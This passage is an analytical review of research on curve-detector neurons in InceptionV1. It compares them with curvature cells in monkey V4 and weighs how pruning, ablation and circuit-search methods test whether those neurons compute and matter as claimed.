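The constants μ_c and μ_a are the cell's preferred curvature and angle, and σ_c and σ_a set how selective it is for each. One cell preferred a sharp point on the left of the shape, at 180 degrees, and its σ_a was 23 degrees. An equally sharp point 46 degrees away would produce about 14% of the cell's maximum response. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with this cell's measured responses.

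*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* also suggests that V4 favors curves. It describes images synthesized to drive sites in the monkey visual system, a biological counterpart to feature visualization. The researchers scored the images with 249 AlexNet units that prefer curved patterns to straight ones. In one monkey, the V4 images scored 0.10 on a standardized scale, compared with −0.12 for V1 and V2 and 0.02 for IT, the area after V4. The differences are small, and the scores come from an artificial network.

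### How closely the two kinds of detector match

The artificial and biological detectors both prefer curves that face a particular way, but they differ in several respects.

| | Curve detectors in 3b | Curvature cells in V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main drawn stimuli | Single arcs and angles | Closed shapes |
| Position of the curve | Relative to the neuron's window | Relative to the centre of the shape |
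| Curvature | Each neuron accepts a wide range of radii | Preferences range from concave to sharply convex |
| Coverage | All ten neurons measured, with gaps between them | A sample of 109 cells |

The difference in coverage is partly due to access. A researcher can test every neuron in layer 3b and identify a gap with confidence, but an orientation missing from a sample of 109 V4 cells might be common elsewhere in V4.

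Another difference concerns which side of the curve belongs to an object. An arch can be the top of a ball, where the object bulges outwards, or the underside of a bridge, where it curves inwards. *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* gives these two cases opposite signs when measuring the cells' preferences. InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are largely invariant to fill and brightness, seem to respond similarly in both cases.

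Pospisil and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing AlexNet with Pasupathy and Connor's shapes and fitting the same formula to its units. The formula fitted many units about as well as it fitted V4 cells. Good fits depended on training. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none matched the best V4 cells. After the researchers corrected for noise in the recordings, the formula fitted the typical V4 cell somewhat better than the typical unit in any layer of AlexNet.

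Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer shows that a good fit can be misleading. Its responses had a correlation of 0.78 with the formula, and it seemed to detect sharp points at the upper left. In photographs, however, it responded best to lines in a particular direction, which the pointed shapes happened to contain. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still gave 87% of its maximum overall response, but its pattern of responses across the shapes was almost unrelated to the earlier one. The response patterns of V4 cells change much less when shapes move, and only AlexNet's deepest four layers were typically as stable.

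Units in AlexNet's third to fifth layers more often responded to parts of an object's outline, such as the rounded top of a white dog's head. The second-to-last layer matched V4 best overall, and it is far deeper than InceptionV1's curve detectors. Layer 3b may therefore correspond better to a stage before V4's object-centred code than to V4 itself.

### Different mechanisms behind the same tuning

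Researchers have proposed several ways the brain could compute curvature. *Feature integration and object representations along the dorsal stream visual hierarchy* summarizes one account, in which V4 combines neighbouring orientation responses from V1 and V2 into angles and curves. This resembles the tangent rule.

Citti and Liontou (2026), in *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex*, place curvature-sensitive cells earlier, in V1, where the cells pool the output of orientation cells. Their model is mathematical and includes no new recordings. It treats shifts, rotations and changes of size as the natural symmetries of these cells, but InceptionV1's architecture builds in only shifts.

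A different proposal relies on endstopped cells, which respond more to a short line than to a long one. A tight curve soon bends away from a cell's preferred direction, so it affects the cell much as a short line does. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* builds shape detectors from such cells and compares them with the 75 of Pasupathy and Connor's 109 cells that had the clearest preferences.

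The responses of V4 cells do little to distinguish such models. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compares a model that has an intermediate curvature stage with HMAX, an older model that goes straight from orientation to shape. On the shapes used for fitting, the median correlation with the cells was 0.71 for the curvature model and 0.72 for HMAX. On new shapes, it was 0.60 for the curvature model and 0.57 for HMAX. If two models with different stages can fit the same cells almost equally well, similar tuning in InceptionV1 and V4 is weak evidence that they share a circuit.

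Shared image statistics could explain the similarity instead. Smooth outlines are common in the world, and any system that has to recognize objects can use them. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes VisNet, a model of the visual system whose output neurons learned to respond to particular curvatures at particular places on a shape, much like V4 cells. VisNet learns differently from InceptionV1, so this kind of tuning does not depend on one training method. Evolution and gradient descent could each have produced curve detectors, in different ways, because curves are useful.

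The parallel still makes it less likely that curve detectors are an accident of InceptionV1's architecture, and it supports the view that curvature is a natural intermediate step between edges and objects. Researchers could test the role of image statistics by training the same network on images made only of straight-edged objects. If curve detectors no longer formed, image statistics would be the likely reason they form elsewhere.

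Olah and colleagues thought that discovering a feature in artificial networks first and then finding it in animals would be very strong evidence for universality. They considered this more convincing than a parallel with a feature already known in the brain, and mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence, because biologists already believed that the brain had them.

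In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded cells in mouse V1 and trained a network to predict their responses. They used the network to design 20 images for each cell that were as different as possible but were all predicted to excite the cell strongly. When shown to the mice, these images produced on average 75% of the response to each cell's best image. Many cells had a receptive field with two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and one that responded to shifted pieces of a texture. In 76.5% of cells, the flexible part preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

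This is encouraging for universality, but it is a match between features, not circuits. The tangent rule predicts more specifically that, if V4 also uses inhibition to suppress echoes, silencing the cells that prefer the reversed curve should make a curvature cell start responding to that curve.

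## Whether the evidence shows that a neuron carries out an algorithm

Curve detectors in other networks and curve-sensitive cells in monkeys make it more plausible that curves are worth detecting, but they can't show what a particular neuron in InceptionV1 computes. The direct case consists of seven arguments that Olah and colleagues listed in *Zoom In*, four about responses to images and three about circuits.

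| Argument | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization: images optimized to excite the neuron contain curves | The neuron needs a clock, wheel or other object to fire | What else excites it weakly |
| Photographs: the strongest responses come from curves at the expected orientation | Curves excite the neuron only in artificial images | Whether something that accompanies curves is responsible |
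| Drawn curves: the response varies with orientation and radius as expected | The neuron responds equally to lines and sharp corners | Responses to shapes nobody drew |
| Rotated photographs: the response passes from one neuron to the next | Members of the family detect unrelated patterns | What their common pattern is |
| Construction: the weights from lines and early curves follow the tangent rule | Selectivity for curves is an accident of the test images | What the many small weights do |
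| Use: neurons in 4a combine the outputs into circles and spirals | The next layer ignores the outputs | How much classification depends on them |
| Hand-written circuit: a copy built on the same rule responds similarly | The rule is too weak to produce the tuning | Whether InceptionV1 also does something else |

*Zoom In* draws the fairly modest conclusion that curves make these neurons fire, that each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and that any other stimuli that excite them are rare or have a weaker effect. Olah and colleagues thought this met the standard of evidence in neuroscience, as they understood it. They had taken advice from neuroscientists, including Brian Wandell, who pressed them in 2019 about their not using tuning curves and about the importance of families of neurons.

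### How many of the arguments are independent

*Curve Detectors* argues that if every perspective on a neuron agrees, it is "unlikely we're missing something big". This argument is good only if the methods could fail independently, and several of the seven methods share parts.

The rotation experiment started from photographs that already excited one of the neurons. The group tested the hand-written circuit on the same kind of drawn curves it had used to measure the original neurons. The arguments from construction and use depend on knowing what the neurons in 3a and 4a detect, and the group labelled those neurons largely with feature visualizations. A misleading visualization of an early curve detector could therefore also lead the group to misread the weights. The hand-written circuit also tests a rule that came from studying the weights, so it partly checks the argument from construction.

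That leaves about three sources of evidence that could fail separately: optimized images, responses to photographs and drawings, and the weights. If each argument had a 30% chance of pointing to curves even when the neuron detected something else, seven independent arguments would all be wrong about once in 4,600 cases, but three would all be wrong about once in 37.

Having more arguments also doesn't help rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same results. Some rivals predict different results. A neuron that detected clocks would not respond to a plain arc, and one that detected any edge in the right place would respond as strongly to a corner as to a curve. But a neuron that detects curves and also responds weakly to some common texture could pass all seven tests. The arguments are therefore much stronger evidence for the neuron's main function than against a minor second one.

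### Three meanings of "detects curves"

The claim that a neuron detects curves can mean that its activity tracks curves, that the weights described by the OpenAI group produce this activity, or that the network relies on this activity to classify images. Each could be true without the next. A neuron could track curves through some unknown computation, or it could compute them exactly as described but have almost no effect on how the network classifies images.

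In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions from the history of neuroscience. They point out that information can be present in part of a system without contributing to the system's behaviour. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorize the object.

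Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide explanations of a component into those about what activates it and those about what happens afterwards, and prefer to have both. Six of the seven arguments about curve detectors concern what makes the neurons fire or how the network could compute that response. Only the argument from use concerns what happens afterwards, and it covers only the next layer.

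### Do the described weights produce the activity?

There is strong evidence that the neuron's activity tracks curves, at least when that activity is high. It is harder to establish how much of the activity comes from the tangent rule, because the pictures of the weights leave out thousands of small weights.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, returned to 3b:379 with a different method. They worked at Harvard, so their study is also a check by another group. For each activation h_i in the preceding layer, they calculated its contribution to the neuron's response f:

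S_i = h_i · ∂f/∂h_i

The derivative measures how much f changes when h_i changes slightly. They then added up the positive contributions to get E⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to get E⁻, so that

f ≈ E⁺ − E⁻

The two totals give information that the response alone does not. In a hypothetical example, an image with 60 units of excitation and 10 of inhibition produces a response of 50, and so does an image with 500 and 450. In the second image, inhibition prevents a very strong response. Hamblin and colleagues argue that images like this are best for studying negative weights. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so making a negative sum larger has no effect on the output, and inhibition matters when it cancels excitation that would otherwise make the neuron fire.

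They plotted both totals for 3b:379 across the ImageNet validation photographs. The images that excited the neuron most contained curves at its preferred orientation, and those that inhibited it most contained opposing curves, which agrees with the original study. Patches of uniform colour produced almost no excitation or inhibition. Some photographs produced a lot of both because they had a suitable curve in one place and an opposing curve in another. The tangent rule explains all of these cases.

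Hamblin and colleagues found another set of photographs harder to interpret. In these, different channels strongly excited and inhibited the neuron at the same position. The photographs might contain a mixture of lines that partly fits the curve, but superposition could produce the same pattern. If features overlap in the preceding layer, an unrelated feature can excite the neuron by accident, and the network may have learned negative weights to cancel the effect. Some of the neuron's weights would then have nothing to do with recognizing curves, even though the neuron had no second function.

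### Cutting a circuit down to its important weights

One way to measure how much of a neuron's behaviour a few connections explain is to remove the others. An earlier paper from the same Harvard group, *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, does this automatically. It treats each small grid of weights between two neurons, called a kernel, as one connection. A kernel's score is the average size of

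a · ∂f/∂a

where a is the kernel's output at one position and f is the activation of the neuron under study. The method keeps the highest-scoring kernels, sets the rest to zero and does no retraining, so any circuit it finds was already in the network.

The researchers tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1 and AlexNet. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels and compared the activations before and after pruning on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Choosing kernels by derivative-based scores preserved the activations better than choosing them by weight size. In a version of AlexNet that they had trained to have fewer large weights, the activations of all 896 neurons tested had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals when half of the kernels were kept. One AlexNet neuron's responses stayed highly correlated with the originals with only 13 of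 its 12,864 kernels left.

These results make it plausible that a small part of the curve circuit produces most of its behavior, but they don't demonstrate it. InceptionV1 has 57 convolutions, so a sample of 60 neurons averages only about one per convolution, and the paper doesn't single out any curve detector.

Its closest experiment concerns an AlexNet neuron that detects concentric circles. The researchers drew 90-degree arcs of many sizes and orientations, then pruned the circuit to preserve the neuron's response to one arc. The remaining circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations. A circuit for an arc at a different orientation shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. This fits the way InceptionV1 assembles circles from separate curve detectors. Right-angled corners inhibited the AlexNet neuron, so it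 was selective for arcs rather than responding to any edge near the circle.

The paper also shows how to look for a second function. One neuron responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. A circuit pruned to preserve the response to terriers lost the response to cylinders first, and the reverse was true of a circuit pruned for cylinders. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of image and split them at random, the circuits for the two halves were nearly the same, so the separation came from the kind of image and was not a side effect of pruning.

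The same test could be run on the photographs without a labelled curve, which produced 45% of 3b:379's output. A researcher could prune the circuit to preserve the neuron's response to clear curves, then check whether it still responds to these other photographs. If those responses disappeared much sooner than the response to clear curves, they would depend on different weights, and the neuron would be more likely to have a second function. If they survived, faint curves or well-placed edges would be the better explanation.

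Such a test needs a measure that penalizes any departure from the original neuron. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extends the method to whole categories and reports that pruned circuits often scored higher than the full network on the paper's accuracy measure. The median peak was 188% of the unpruned score, with 13.3% of the connections remaining. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to manage competing pathways. A circuit that scores higher than the full network may be useful, but it doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour.

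### Does the network rely on the curve detectors?

The obvious test is ablation, which means removing the neurons and seeing what the network can no longer do. *Curve Detectors* mentions ablating neurons by editing circuits as a technique that came out of the project, but gives no results for curve neurons. The edit Olah presented in 2020 removed a detector of dogs' heads and necks. Sharkey and colleagues write that the OpenAI group validated its account by substituting handcrafted parts for the originals. That would be relevant here, but *Curve Circuits* instead describes a comparison on drawn curves.

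A fall in accuracy after ablation would be good evidence that the network uses the curve detectors. A small fall would be harder to interpret because other neurons might supply the same information. Double-curve neurons respond to some of the same curves, and Gorton found additional curve features that are not apparent from individual neurons. Suppose removing either the ten curve detectors or the other sources of curve information lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 5. Removing only one would wrongly suggest that the network makes little use of curves.

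The effect of a disruption also depends on how long it lasts. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing is disrupted immediately when one brain region is briefly silenced but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Silencing the region also disturbs other circuits that depend on it, so the immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution. Setting the curve detectors to zero in a finished network is like the brief silencing. Retraining the network without them would test whether it could learn to compensate, not whether the existing network relies on them.

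Leavitt and Morcos likewise warn that ablating single neurons cannot show whether a kind of selectivity is sufficient for good performance or whether a network needs it. For this reason, they had developed a way to control neurons' selectivity for categories during training. An equivalent experiment for curves would discourage the network from developing neurons each tuned to a single orientation, then measure how well it classified photographs.

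Even if removing the neurons had a large effect, that would not establish what they contribute. The network might recognize clocks less well because it had lost information about the position and orientation of each arc, or because the next layer had lost a general source of excitation. Hu and colleagues recommend tests for which competing explanations predict different results.

Layer 4a of InceptionV1 allows a natural test, because it detects both circles and evolutes, which have the same arcs facing the opposite way. A researcher could show the network a circle and swap the activations of curve detectors with opposite orientations, as far as gaps in the curve detector family allow. If layer 4a uses these neurons as the group described, its circle detectors should respond less and its evolute detectors more. If the neurons supply only general excitation, the swap should make little difference.

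### What an automated search found in InceptionV1

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested whether circuits in InceptionV1 affect the model's outputs, but it did not test curve circuits. Its method scores each pair of neurons in successive layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by its influence on the later one. It averages the scores over example images, then repeatedly selects the neurons with the strongest connections to the rest of the circuit.

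Given 100 photographs of cars and set to select five neurons per layer, the method recovered all four neurons in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. It also found others that respond to cars. The earlier circuit therefore included the right neurons but not all of them.

For a more controlled test, they made images that each contained objects from two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. The 20 combinations drew on ten categories. They retrained InceptionV1 to name the combination, searched its last three layers for the circuit for each object, and blocked that circuit. The procedure had four steps:

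1. Run the network normally and save its activations.
2. Set the circuit's neurons in one layer to zero.
3. Recompute the next layer.
4. Restore the saved activations of every neuron in that layer that is outside the circuit, then let the network finish.

Blocking the circuit that the method found for an object greatly reduced accuracy on combinations that included that object. For instance, with the sports car circuit blocked, a network given a sports car and a loafer was about equally likely to choose any combination with a loafer. Blocking neurons chosen for their large weights had a negligible effect, much like blocking random neurons.

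That last result suggests that reading circuits from the largest weights can be misleading. A large weight does little if the earlier neuron is inactive on the relevant images, or if later layers make little use of the result. The finding does not necessarily apply to curves, because the experiment concerned the last layers of a retrained network, and choosing neurons by weight alone is cruder than the group's procedure, which also included examining what each neuron detects and tracing the causes of its response in photographs.

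The blocking procedure could test each use of a curve detector separately. For example, researchers could remove the curve detectors' input to the circle detectors of 4a and leave their input to every other neuron intact. A drop in accuracy mainly on categories with round parts, such as clocks, would support the account of how the network uses curves. If accuracy fell equally on all categories, that would suggest the circle detectors do more than detect circles.

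### Predictions that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos's main recommendation was that interpretability researchers state and test specific, falsifiable hypotheses. Just over four years later, Sharkey and colleagues said that treating hypotheses as conclusions had been common in the field. They proposed checking how well an explanation predicts the network's behaviour.

Olah and colleagues had already answered the demand by arguing that understanding a circuit means being able to predict the effect of editing it. If the circuit is small enough, researchers can calculate that effect. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a true statement about a small circuit is much less informative than a true statement about the network. They hoped researchers could eventually break claims about the network down into claims about circuits.

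The group's account of the curve circuit makes testable predictions. For example, it implies that early curve detectors with the opposite orientation help suppress echoes. In the simplified case described earlier, deleting the inhibitory connection raises the total for the preferred curve from 8 to 10 and the total for the reversed curve from −8 to 2, so the neuron should develop an echo a fifth as strong as its main response. In the real network, inhibition from line detectors might still hide the echo, but the total for the reversed curve should rise if the account of inhibition is correct.

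The claim of purity is harder to test because it lacks a threshold. *Curve Detectors* says that any second function would have to be rare, and treats weak responses to edges and angles as an extension of curve detection. Almost any weak response could be described that way after the fact. A stricter version would specify beforehand which images count as curves, who will label them and what share of the neuron's output may come from other images. If the limit were 20%, for instance, and 45% of the output came from images that independent labellers judged to have no suitable curves, the claim would fail.

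Some of the group's other claims could have failed when tested. The hand-written detectors could have had the wrong tuning, and corners could have excited the neurons as much as arcs. These experiments tested the neuron's main function and whether the tangent rule is sufficient for it. Testing whether the rule is complete, or whether the network relies on it, requires editing InceptionV1.

### An easy case that took months

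The researchers chose curves partly because they were easy to study, and people already expected a vision system to detect them. Success with curves might therefore be weak evidence about neurons that detect something people have no word for.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises this worry and responds with the neurons it studies, which detect a change from fine to coarse detail. The researchers had not expected to find these neurons, but could explain them with the same methods they used for curves. In hindsight, the neurons are also useful, since a sharp object often stands against a blurred background.

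This is a good answer to the claim that researchers can find only what they already have in mind, but a weaker one to the charge of choosing easy cases, because these neurons are also in an early layer, form a family of rotated copies and respond to a pattern that is simple to draw. In 2020, Olah counted about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons as well understood, including about 80% of those in early vision. If "early vision" means the five layers up to 3b, which have 1,056 neurons, the group understood only about 24% of the rest.

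The work was also slow. *Curve Detectors* reports that the group expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. According to the article, though, the group understood the basics at first glance and spent most of this time on details. Feature visualizations and photographs usually reveal a family's main function within seconds. Some techniques developed for curves also made later studies easier.

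A quick look at a neuron's visualization can be unreliable. When the Harvard group reduced an AlexNet neuron to 13 kernels, the most important part of the computation seemed to be a check for a magenta dot on one side, although the visualization suggested something far more complicated. A quick look can also support only the claim that a neuron tracks something. The evidence about how the network computes the response came from months of work on curves, so it is misleading to present the time a quick look takes as the time the whole investigation takes.

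Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, was impressed by the thoroughness of the Circuits articles and often found the first three kinds of evidence convincing before the researchers presented three more. Shah also thought that reimplementing about 50,000 parameters was good validation of the approach and showed that at least the person who wrote the weights understood the curve detectors. But Shah noted that large language models have billions of parameters.

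A small language model with one billion parameters is 20,000 times the size of the curve circuit. If one person needed three months to study each piece the size of that circuit, the whole model would take 5,000 years. Repeated structure would reduce the work, as it did for curves, and so would automation. Rajaram and colleagues needed only example images to find the car circuit with their search method, and Sharkey and colleagues describe studies in which AI systems predict a component's activations from a written explanation. These methods speed up finding circuits and testing descriptions of them, but a person or an automated system still has to work out what the weights in a circuit compute.

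Studying a few neurons in detail can also give researchers known results to check new ones against. Sharkey and colleagues compare well-studied networks to the fruit flies and mice that biologists use in this way. Curve detectors already serve this purpose to some extent. Hamblin's group tried its analysis of inhibition on 3b:379, and Gorton used the curve family to judge what a sparse autoencoder had found. Sharkey and colleagues add that a field that studied only such examples could produce many true statements about networks but little practical benefit.
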